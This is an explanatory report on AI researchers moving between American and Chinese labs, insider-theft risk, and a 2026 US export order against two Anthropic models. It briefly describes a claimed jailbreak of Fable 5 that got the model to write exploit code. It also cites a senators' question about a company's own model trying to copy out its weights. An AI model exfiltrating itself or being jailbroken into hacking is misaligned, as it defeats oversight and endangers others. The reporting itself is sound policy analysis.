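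He left in September 2025. That December, Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, made him its chief AI scientist and head of its language-model department at age 28, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026).

Tencent launched a preview of its Hy3 model in April and said it had rebuilt its pre-training and reinforcement learning systems since February (Tencent, 2026). The preview matched the top Chinese models but was behind those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm*. In November, Tencent released Hy4 and ranked it among the world's leading open-source models (Tencent, 2026).

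The timing suggests that Yao changed how Tencent trains its models, but not that he used anything confidential. His time at OpenAI should have helped most with post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and act. Yet Yicai's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that his team named post-training as an area where Hy4 had significant room for improvement. This is mild evidence that he didn't bring a complete training recipe with him, although Tencent might have lacked the chips or data to use one.

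Yao also brought an ambition more common in California than in China, where companies have tended to concentrate on practical applications. In remarks that CNBC translated and Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, he said he wants to build a long-term organisation in China to develop artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level). A company can't protect a goal as a trade secret, but Yao's may affect what Tencent spends money on.

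### More recent moves

Tencent hired a second OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, in July 2026 to work on models that combine images and text, according to Zheng's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (2026). TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reported that by September he was in charge of all the Hunyuan team's multimodal models. He has been there too briefly for anyone to judge what he has added.

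Wang Ruochen was reported in late November to have left OpenAI and returned to China. He had joined after finishing his doctorate in February 2025 and led the development of a voice model that OpenAI demonstrated at the launch of GPT-5. His next job was still unconfirmed, according to *消息称OpenAI研究员王若宸已离职回国* (杨, 2026). Wang started university in Shanghai but took his first degree at the University of Michigan, so the talent counts based on first degrees would record him as an American moving to China.

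Researchers also move from Chinese companies to American ones. Qiao Siyuan left Google for ByteDance after Wu did, and went to Meta later in 2025. Jiang Lu, who had led ByteDance's video generation research, moved to Apple the same year, as TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reported. Both presumably know things about ByteDance's methods that their new employers would find useful.

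### Why the law rarely prevents these moves

Trade-secret law protects a company's confidential information but not a person's general skill. A researcher who has become good at diagnosing failed training runs can use that skill anywhere. The exact settings that fixed a particular run may be a trade secret, which the researcher must not disclose or use after leaving. But the former employer would have to show that the researcher did so, and the evidence may be inside a private training run in Shenzhen.

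Companies in some American states can avoid this problem with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has treated most such agreements as void since 1872. The main exception is for people selling a business. Since 2024 the rule has also applied to agreements signed in other states, and an employer that tries to enforce one can be sued.

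California courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" argument, that somebody knows so much that they couldn't do a new job without using their old employer's secrets. Similarly, under the federal law that lets companies sue over trade secrets, a judge may order a former employee not to use a secret but may not stop them from taking a job. The judge may put conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the employee is likely to misuse a secret, not just because they know a lot.

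None of this depends on whether the new employer is Chinese. Export law treats China differently, but it covers only controlled technology, not general skill. A lab can make leaving expensive by paying staff in shares that they lose if they go early, but a company as large as Tencent can afford to compensate them for the lost shares.

California could enforce non-competes, but that would make it harder for American labs to recruit from one another. The vast majority of people who use the freedom to change employers are not going to China.

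### The reasons people give

Sheehan and Zhuang say researchers return to China for varied and often personal reasons. Frontier jobs in China let them live at home and work in their first language. Flights between the US and China were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025, which made it harder to see family.

Suspicion is another reason. Many Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States told the pair that accusations of industrial espionage had brought their work under suspicion, and some said customs officers had searched their devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

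The two best-known people to leave American labs haven't said much about this. Yao told an audience in January 2026 that it felt "great to be back in China" (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). He was a new executive speaking at a public event, so he had little reason to complain about his life in the United States. Reports of Wu's move focus on what ByteDance wanted from him.

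A different Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on large-scale reinforcement learning. According to his website, his research on coding and the use of software tools went into Claude 3.7. He resigned in September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later.

In his blog post *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic to the company's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that he said called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description, but he didn't see how he could stay. The other 60% involved internal matters he couldn't discuss. He also wanted to work at more than one lab, and he still recommended Anthropic as a place for physicists to start in AI.

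Yao's own percentages don't support accounts that treat his departure as a simple protest. But it is rare direct evidence that a lab's public stance on China can help drive away a researcher it wanted to keep. Anthropic did not soften its position afterwards. That December, its head of national security gave the Senate testimony entitled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). A company can believe and say that the Chinese government is dangerous without suspecting its Chinese employees, but Yao's account suggests that some employees will still find it hard to work there.

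### China restricts its own researchers

The Chinese government also fears that its AI researchers will take their knowledge abroad. In May 2026 it emerged that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Officials had long restricted travel by academics and managers of state-owned companies, but not by staff at private AI companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) adds that Beijing had already stopped the co-founders of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company founded in China, from leaving China and ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the company.

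By September the approval requirement extended to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that the requirement isn't a total travel ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction.

Separate border rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be kept in China for six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the measures were not aimed at ordinary travellers.

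These rules could affect Chinese nationals at American labs, including green card holders. One who visited their parents in China might be unable to leave if officials decided that something they had done in America was a crime against national security. No public case shows this happening to a frontier-lab employee under the new rules, but the possibility would give officials another way to pressure them.

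The restrictions also make a job in China less attractive. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Tencent may later need permission to attend a conference in San Diego. The policy could force ambitious researchers in China to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. If many leave early, the policy will have driven out some of the researchers China wanted to keep.

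### Training a rival's leaders, or keeping them away

Those who think hiring Chinese researchers is a mistake can cite Yang, Wu and Yao, who all studied or worked at American institutions and now run important parts of China's AI industry. The people most likely to be offered such jobs are also those who learned the most in America, so a lot of knowledge can reach China even if only a small share of researchers return.

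The opposing argument starts from the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, which found that 87 of 100 researchers stayed in America and ten went to China. If America had never admitted them, many of the 87 would presumably have worked for Chinese companies and universities instead. On this view, turning researchers away to keep a few from China would give it nearly all of them. *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes the wider case that restoring the inflow of foreign talent is the most important step for keeping America's lead.

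Suppose, for a rough calculation, that everyone in the sample would otherwise have worked in China. To show that admitting them was a mistake, critics would need to show that the extra knowledge each returnee took back was worth almost nine times as much as having one of the others work in America instead of China. That threshold would fall to twice as much if a third of the group had gone back, and to equal value if half had. The case for hiring is therefore strong at the return rates seen so far, but would weaken quickly if many more people left.

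Nine times as much is possible for the founder of a major company. But the comparison should include only what America added, and Yang was already a talented student when he arrived. China can also produce strong researchers itself, as DeepSeek's mostly home-grown team shows. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this by calling the team "entirely educated in China".

How long people stay also matters. Wu worked at Google for 17 years before ByteDance hired him, and it would be hard to argue that Google lost more than it gained. Yao spent about a year at OpenAI and Wang less than two. Someone who leaves after a short time may have contributed relatively little while learning methods that are still new, so these two departures are the critics' strongest examples.

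A ban on employing Chinese nationals at frontier labs would still be poorly suited to these cases. It would not have kept Yang out of Carnegie Mellon. Wu may have become an American citizen during his years at Google, in which case the ban would not have applied to him. It would have kept out the physicist Yao, whose work improved Claude and who then took his experience to another American lab.

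## The Senate's 2026 questions about Chinese nationals at AI companies

Nobody outside the frontier labs knows how many Chinese nationals they employ, or how many of them can access model weights. On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks of Indiana asked for these figures in letters to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Each letter contained the same nine questions and the senators' reasons for concern about Chinese staff.

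### What the senators wanted to know

Two of the questions in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) directly concerned Chinese nationals. The senators asked how many each company employs, how many have "direct or indirect privileged access" to weights or closely related material, and how that number has changed. They also asked which jobs, if any, each company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals.

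The other questions covered:

- how the company vets staff and monitors those with special access
- which weaknesses to insider threats the leading companies share
- whether it can protect its weights and other secrets from China
- how many people of any nationality can reach the weights
- whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft by China or another foreign actor
- whether it would tell the government if one of its own models tried to copy out weights or send secrets to China
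- what help it wants from Congress or the government

Anyone with full answers could work out what share of the people with access to each company's model weights are Chinese nationals. That figure would be useful, but it would leave out naturalised Americans born in China. It would also be little help in assessing who knows algorithmic secrets, since many employees know them without having access to the weights.

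The question about closed jobs is awkward for companies. "Chinese national" includes green-card holders, and the law against citizenship-status discrimination protects most of them. If a company says it closed a job to all Chinese nationals on its own judgement, that answer could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it. A company that closed none would have to explain that to two senators who think China is targeting its staff.

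The companies had until 20 May to reply, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, but the version on Banks's website gives 26 May. None of the nine appears to have published an answer, though some may have replied privately.

In August, Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about AI models that companies use internally but have not released. He asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He had asked the companies much the same question in April, and he cited no answers from them.

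### Why an honest employee could still be a risk

The argument for concern does not require most Chinese researchers to be disloyal, or any of them to want to help Beijing. It has four parts:

1. China's government and companies want American AI technology.
2. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence agencies.
3. Officials can threaten the family or property in China of a researcher who refuses.
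4. Security at the labs is weak enough for one person with access to take something extremely valuable.

If all four are true, an employee with a clean record and no wish to harm anyone could steal after a single phone call from home. A background check before the call would find nothing. The possible loss is also large. Grassley and Banks wrote that taking model weights is more like stealing the finished product than stealing a blueprint.

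### China's interest in American AI

Much of the recent evidence that Chinese companies want American AI concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described that report in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three US security agencies accused China-based AI companies in September of using distillation against frontier models.

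A hacking group aligned with China also tried to steal AI policy experts' logins by posing as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House official, according to the security company Proofpoint (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*).

None of these methods requires an employee inside a lab. A company can distil a model through a large number of customer accounts, and a hacker can break in with a stolen password. But Toner explained that distillation can't capture a whole model, so a buyer who wanted the weights would still have a reason to look for an insider.

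It is less clear how much of this the Chinese government directs. Toner urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether the government helps them.

Linwei Ding's copying at Google is the best-documented insider theft of American AI secrets. Toner listed two other thefts, both by outsiders. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal message channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner did not attribute either attack to China.

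### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about that work secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for such help, and Article 10 lets them operate outside China. The police can detain someone who obstructs intelligence work for up to 15 days, with heavier punishment if the obstruction is a crime. The law doesn't specify whether refusing to help counts as obstruction.

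Lawyers disagree about how far the duty in Article 7 extends. The article does not exempt citizens who live abroad, but the duty applies only "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests.

The best-known argument about the law involved Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Its lawyers told American regulators that the law didn't oblige the company to spy through its products and didn't bind its foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that this missed the point because Chinese officials can pressure a company or a person whether or not a statute authorises it.

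Clarke's answer is persuasive, but it also makes the law less important to the argument than American politicians suggest. A Chinese official can't arrest anyone in San Francisco for ignoring Article 7, so the duty matters to researchers there mainly if they plan to go home or have people or property in China that officials can reach. Officials would have almost the same leverage over those researchers if the law were repealed.

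There is a legal reason to treat citizenship as important. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and its citizens lose their Chinese nationality if they settle abroad and choose to take another. Article 7 therefore formally applies to Chinese researchers with visas or green cards but not to naturalised Americans, although officials can reach a naturalised American's relatives in China just as easily. No public case shows an AI lab employee receiving a demand under the law.

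### Threats to relatives

The senators based this part of their argument on an April 2025 report that they did not name. They wrote that it describes China's Ministry of State Security as targeting ethnic Chinese people as national policy. According to their summary, the Chinese Communist Party also pressures Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and those with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable. The letters gave no example of this happening to anyone.

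There is good evidence that people working for the Chinese government have used families in this way for other purposes. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official in New Jersey to return to China. Those involved had brought his elderly father from China to pass on the threat. If officials would do that to bring back a fugitive, it is reasonable to think they might do it to get the training methods of a leading AI model.

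Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic also warned in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, and saying that staff "could" be pressured doesn't mean any have been. Anthropic was more definite about job applicants with false identities, writing that they "have been" targeting the company.

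No public case shows a foreign government coercing an employee of an American AI lab, but that is only weak reassurance. A researcher whose parents are under threat has strong reason to keep quiet, and if the FBI learned of the threats, agents might watch the people making them instead of bringing a case.

The known recruitments, though, began with attractive offers. The Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun invited his target at GE Aviation to give a talk. Ding had a recruiter, a job offer and the hope of getting rich. Threats may come later or leave fewer traces, but judging by the public record, money and flattery are more likely to be the usual method, and they also work on people with no relatives in China.

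The senators' reasoning also fits poorly with the number they asked for. They stressed family and financial ties but asked the companies to count employees by citizenship. A company can look up citizenship in its personnel files, but to learn about family ties it would have to question employees about their relatives, which is far more intrusive.

### Weak security at the labs

The evidence for weak security at AI labs is strong, and much of it comes from people who have worked on the problem. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff worked on models on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks.

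Harris's brother Edouard, the firm's technology chief, described a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The Harrises thought this was foolish because a thief might hide what they had stolen. They were right, but the lack of visible theft isn't evidence that theft occurred either. Edouard Harris also said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but he gave the newspaper no examples.

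The labs have tightened security since then. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that most Meta employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

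These measures still leave large gaps. RAND has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. In December 2026 Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that neither company had fully reached level three, and that China could defeat defences at that level. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relays her assessment and adds that Anthropic admitted in August that its security was not good enough to stop sophisticated insiders. It also reports that both companies have developed software able to break some encryption standards, so a theft in 2026 could do much more harm than one in 2023.

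The theft of a lab's model weights would be a disaster for the lab whether the thief was a Chinese national or a disgruntled American engineer. Weak security makes every insider more dangerous. It supports the case against Chinese staff in particular only if they are more likely than others to steal or to come under pressure, and there is much less public evidence of that than of weak security.

### The April hearing

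A week before the letters went out, the Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". Senator Thom Tillis, who chaired it in Grassley's absence, warned of Chinese intellectual property theft on a huge scale. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) puts the estimated cost to the United States at $400–600 billion a year. That estimate covers all intellectual property, including patents and trademarks, and doesn't separate out AI labs' losses or the share involving their employees.

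In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tom Lyons introduced himself as a career CIA officer and co-founder of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. In *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, Macias (2026) reports that a former CIA officer told the senators that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and used the technology to build a company. The engineer, Ding, did found a company, but the judge in his case later found that he never used the documents he took to build a product, and acquitted him of stealing them for China's benefit.

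Toner also took the risk from insiders seriously. She told the committee that an algorithmic secret may be only a sentence long, and that such secrets often travel between companies and countries "inside the heads of researchers" who change jobs. She thought state employment laws might be discouraging companies from vetting and monitoring staff closely, and wanted Congress to consider removing such obstacles. But she warned against "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures", because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI.

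She also disputed the assumption, behind much of the debate, that all of China's progress came from theft. She wrote that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on that assumption. Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his allies had taken nearly the opposite view in January, writing that China was America's main competitor in AI "only because it has stolen" American technology.

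The case for cutting off China's access to American labs depends on who is right. If China can't keep up without stealing, the cutoff would slow it severely and might be worth losing many good researchers. If China's own scientists are doing much of the work, the cutoff would slow it less and send it more researchers. China's output of AI researchers and DeepSeek's mostly home-trained team both support Toner's view. Cotton's "only" is very hard to defend, although theft and distillation have surely helped.

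Before the hearing, Mark Cohen, an intellectual property specialist at the Asia Society, questioned its subject. He wrote in China IPR's *Upcoming Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) that an excessive focus on "IP Theft" had not made the United States more competitive, and he wanted government institutions that would anticipate and manage competing technologies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Dick Durbin, its senior Democrat, condemned the Trump administration in his opening statement for trying to cancel research grants and fire scientists. Both men thought the United States was causing some of the damage itself, though they had different remedies in mind.

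### The proposed ban at national laboratories

Cotton and ten other Republican senators had already asked for a complete ban at the Energy Department's national laboratories. On 13 January 2026, they urged Energy Secretary Chris Wright to stop giving Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). The laboratories do government-funded research on subjects from nuclear weapons to materials and supercomputing. They are also home to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that is building an AI and supercomputing platform for science.

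The senators pointed out that the department had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access, a figure MeriTalk dates to the 2024 fiscal year. It leaves out green-card holders, so they thought there could be hundreds or even thousands more Chinese citizens in the laboratories. The figure counts approvals for access to sites and projects, not jobs, and some of those approved may have come only for a short visit.

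The senators' case has some historical support. The Washington Times (2026), citing the CIA, notes that China obtained secrets about all deployed US nuclear warheads through espionage against the weapons laboratories in the 1990s. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that the senators also argued that Chinese security laws force citizens to help with intelligence work and that vetting can't deal with this. They said screeners could not reliably find out who belonged to the Communist Party, which has about 98 million members.

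The senators made two very different claims in their letter. They wrote that Chinese scientists "can be compelled" to hand over what they have learned, which is a fair warning about what might happen to some people. They also described Chinese nationals who "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", but they offered no evidence for this prediction about thousands of individuals.

Cotton wrote to Wright again on 23 June, this time with Mike Lee of Utah. They complained that the practice was continuing and cited about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026). IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) quotes the two senators as objecting to "thousands of Chinese nationals infiltrating the National Labs each year", although the department itself had approved the visitors.

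In March 2025, the two senators had introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act, which would restrict access by nationals of adversarial countries. They said Democrats were blocking it in committee.

A ban would be easier to impose at the national laboratories than at OpenAI. The government controls access to its own sites and already reserves most classified work for US citizens. The dispute is therefore mainly about unclassified research, much of which scientists intend to publish. A frontier lab publishes few of its methods and has no government clearances, so a Chinese national there might learn more that is worth stealing. Frontier labs also depend more on the people a ban would remove.

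### Guesses about the number of spies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. The following month, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at both companies. This account is second-hand and may leave out qualifications he made.

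Coxon knew the two companies from the inside, and giving up his shares showed some independence. But the figure is one person's opinion. He was an AI researcher, not a counterintelligence officer, and the figure is not tied to any identified spy or incident.

The figure also sounds more alarming than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, each with the same small chance of being a spy. There would be a 90% chance of at least one spy even if the chance for each employee were only about one in 4,300. If a quarter of the staff were Chinese nationals and only they could be spies, the chance for each of them would have to be about one in 1,100.

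So Coxon could be right even if almost every Chinese national at the two companies is innocent. The spies could also be American or British, since Chinese intelligence doesn't recruit only Chinese people. Still, one person who copied the weights of an unreleased model could do more damage than a thousand colleagues could make up for. A lab can't tell from a percentage which employees to watch.

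## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, six weeks after Grassley and Banks wrote to Anthropic and other AI companies, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own employees, use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June. Those 18 days are the closest thing so far to a trial of a nationality rule at a frontier lab, but the trial was messy, and the reported reasons for the order had little to do with staff.

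### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems.

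Officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 pm on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Anthropic asked what the problem was. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its older models online.

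On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted until Lutnick lifted all the controls four days later.

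The table shows which models each group could use without a licence under the two letters. Because of the shutdown, many people who needed no licence still had no access.

| Group | 12–26 June | 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens and green-card holders in the United States | Both | Both |
| Anthropic employees who were foreign persons | Neither | Mythos 5 |
| Foreign employees of approved organisations | Neither | Mythos 5 |
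| Other foreign persons | Neither | Neither |

For four days, an Anthropic engineer on a visa could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version made for the public. This suggests that officials were not worried about engineers on visas.

### A private letter to one company

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American chip companies to restrict sales to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

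Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a regulation that allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against all foreign persons, regardless of country.

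The order applied to employees through the deemed-export rule, which covers sharing controlled technology inside the United States. The Biden administration had introduced a control on some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The letter created a new control on two named models, and Anthropic's foreign staff immediately needed licences.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as receiving technology. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sees only the model's answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members think the department lacks that power now.

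The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could use distillation, training a copy of the model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions that argument, noting that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

These objections are stronger for customers than for employees. Someone who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, so requiring a licence for them has a much firmer legal basis than requiring one for a customer who asks Fable 5 to check a contract. A future order that only barred foreign staff from accessing weights could avoid many of this order's legal problems.

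Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on it.

### Whether the order covered green-card holders

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the restrictions applied to foreign nationals, "even those with green cards". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that only US citizens could have used the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) referred to "any foreign national" and didn't mention green cards.

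Reports that the order covered green-card holders were probably wrong. Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which in export law excludes green-card holders, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm. Lutnick could have defined the term more broadly in his letter, but Harvard Law Review's essay, which came out after Bloomberg had published the text, applies the usual definition.

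The mistake affected the public argument. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said it was absurd to let companies sell AI chips to China while keeping Canadian green-card holders in America from using leading American models. The usual definition exempts green-card holders, so his example was wrong, though it would have been right for a Canadian on a work visa. A rumour also spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known immigrant researcher at Anthropic, couldn't use the company's models, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that he has a green card and was exempt.

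Because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, nobody had to test the definition in practice.

### The reported reasons

Officials mainly cited a claimed jailbreak, meaning a way round a model's safeguards. An administration official said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic refused to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

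The company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials told FOX Business that the method unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic denied this. It said it had tested a range of other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and every one could produce the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the research, also said it was not a jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers with Amazon's examples to check.

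The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw. People close to the company denied this and said the first call from officials had included no details.

Lutnick's letter gave a second reason, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). That risk is the legal test under the regulation he used, so he had to mention it whatever his main worry was. He did not explain how a foreign intelligence service would use the models, though such a service could obviously use a tool that finds software flaws.

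The third reason comes from a single anonymous source, who told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this in their talks with the company about the jailbreak and the controls. Semafor later reported that the government was concerned about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company.

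None of these was an allegation against an Anthropic employee. Users jailbreak a model to get past its safeguards from the outside, and an insider who could copy the weights would not need to. If a partner company in Seoul had let a Chinese group in, barring a French researcher in San Francisco from the model would not have helped.

### The earlier idea of barring foreign staff

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. The outlet's reporters found, according to Just Security, that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. It is unclear how broad this earlier ban would have been, including whether it would have exempted green-card holders.

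OpenAI was among the companies that had objected. The weekend after the letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that American leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This account comes from The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarises The Information's reporting.

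The simplest explanation for Lutnick's first letter is that officials wanted to cut off foreign access quickly and used an export power that covers foreign employees automatically. Although he sent it ten days after the executive order, it was probably not an attempt to introduce the rejected ban by another route. His second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees while most foreign customers had to wait, and none of the reported conditions for lifting his order concerned hiring or vetting. A week before the first letter, a presidential memorandum had offered AI companies help with vetting their staff.

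Politics may also have played a part. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment for that refusal, which Sacks denied. If those observers were right, the order is even weaker evidence of what the government thinks about foreign researchers.

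The other labs still had good reason to worry, because they now knew the government could bar much of their research staff from a model in one afternoon without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

### The effect on Anthropic's staff

Anthropic had roughly 3,000 employees at the time. Managers first told them the problem was foreign companies getting access to the models, and later that it was a serious vulnerability, according to longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), a repost of a summary of New York Times reporting. Six days after the letter, many employees still didn't know why the government had acted. One asked colleagues in a chat whether the company was being "bullied based on bad vibes".

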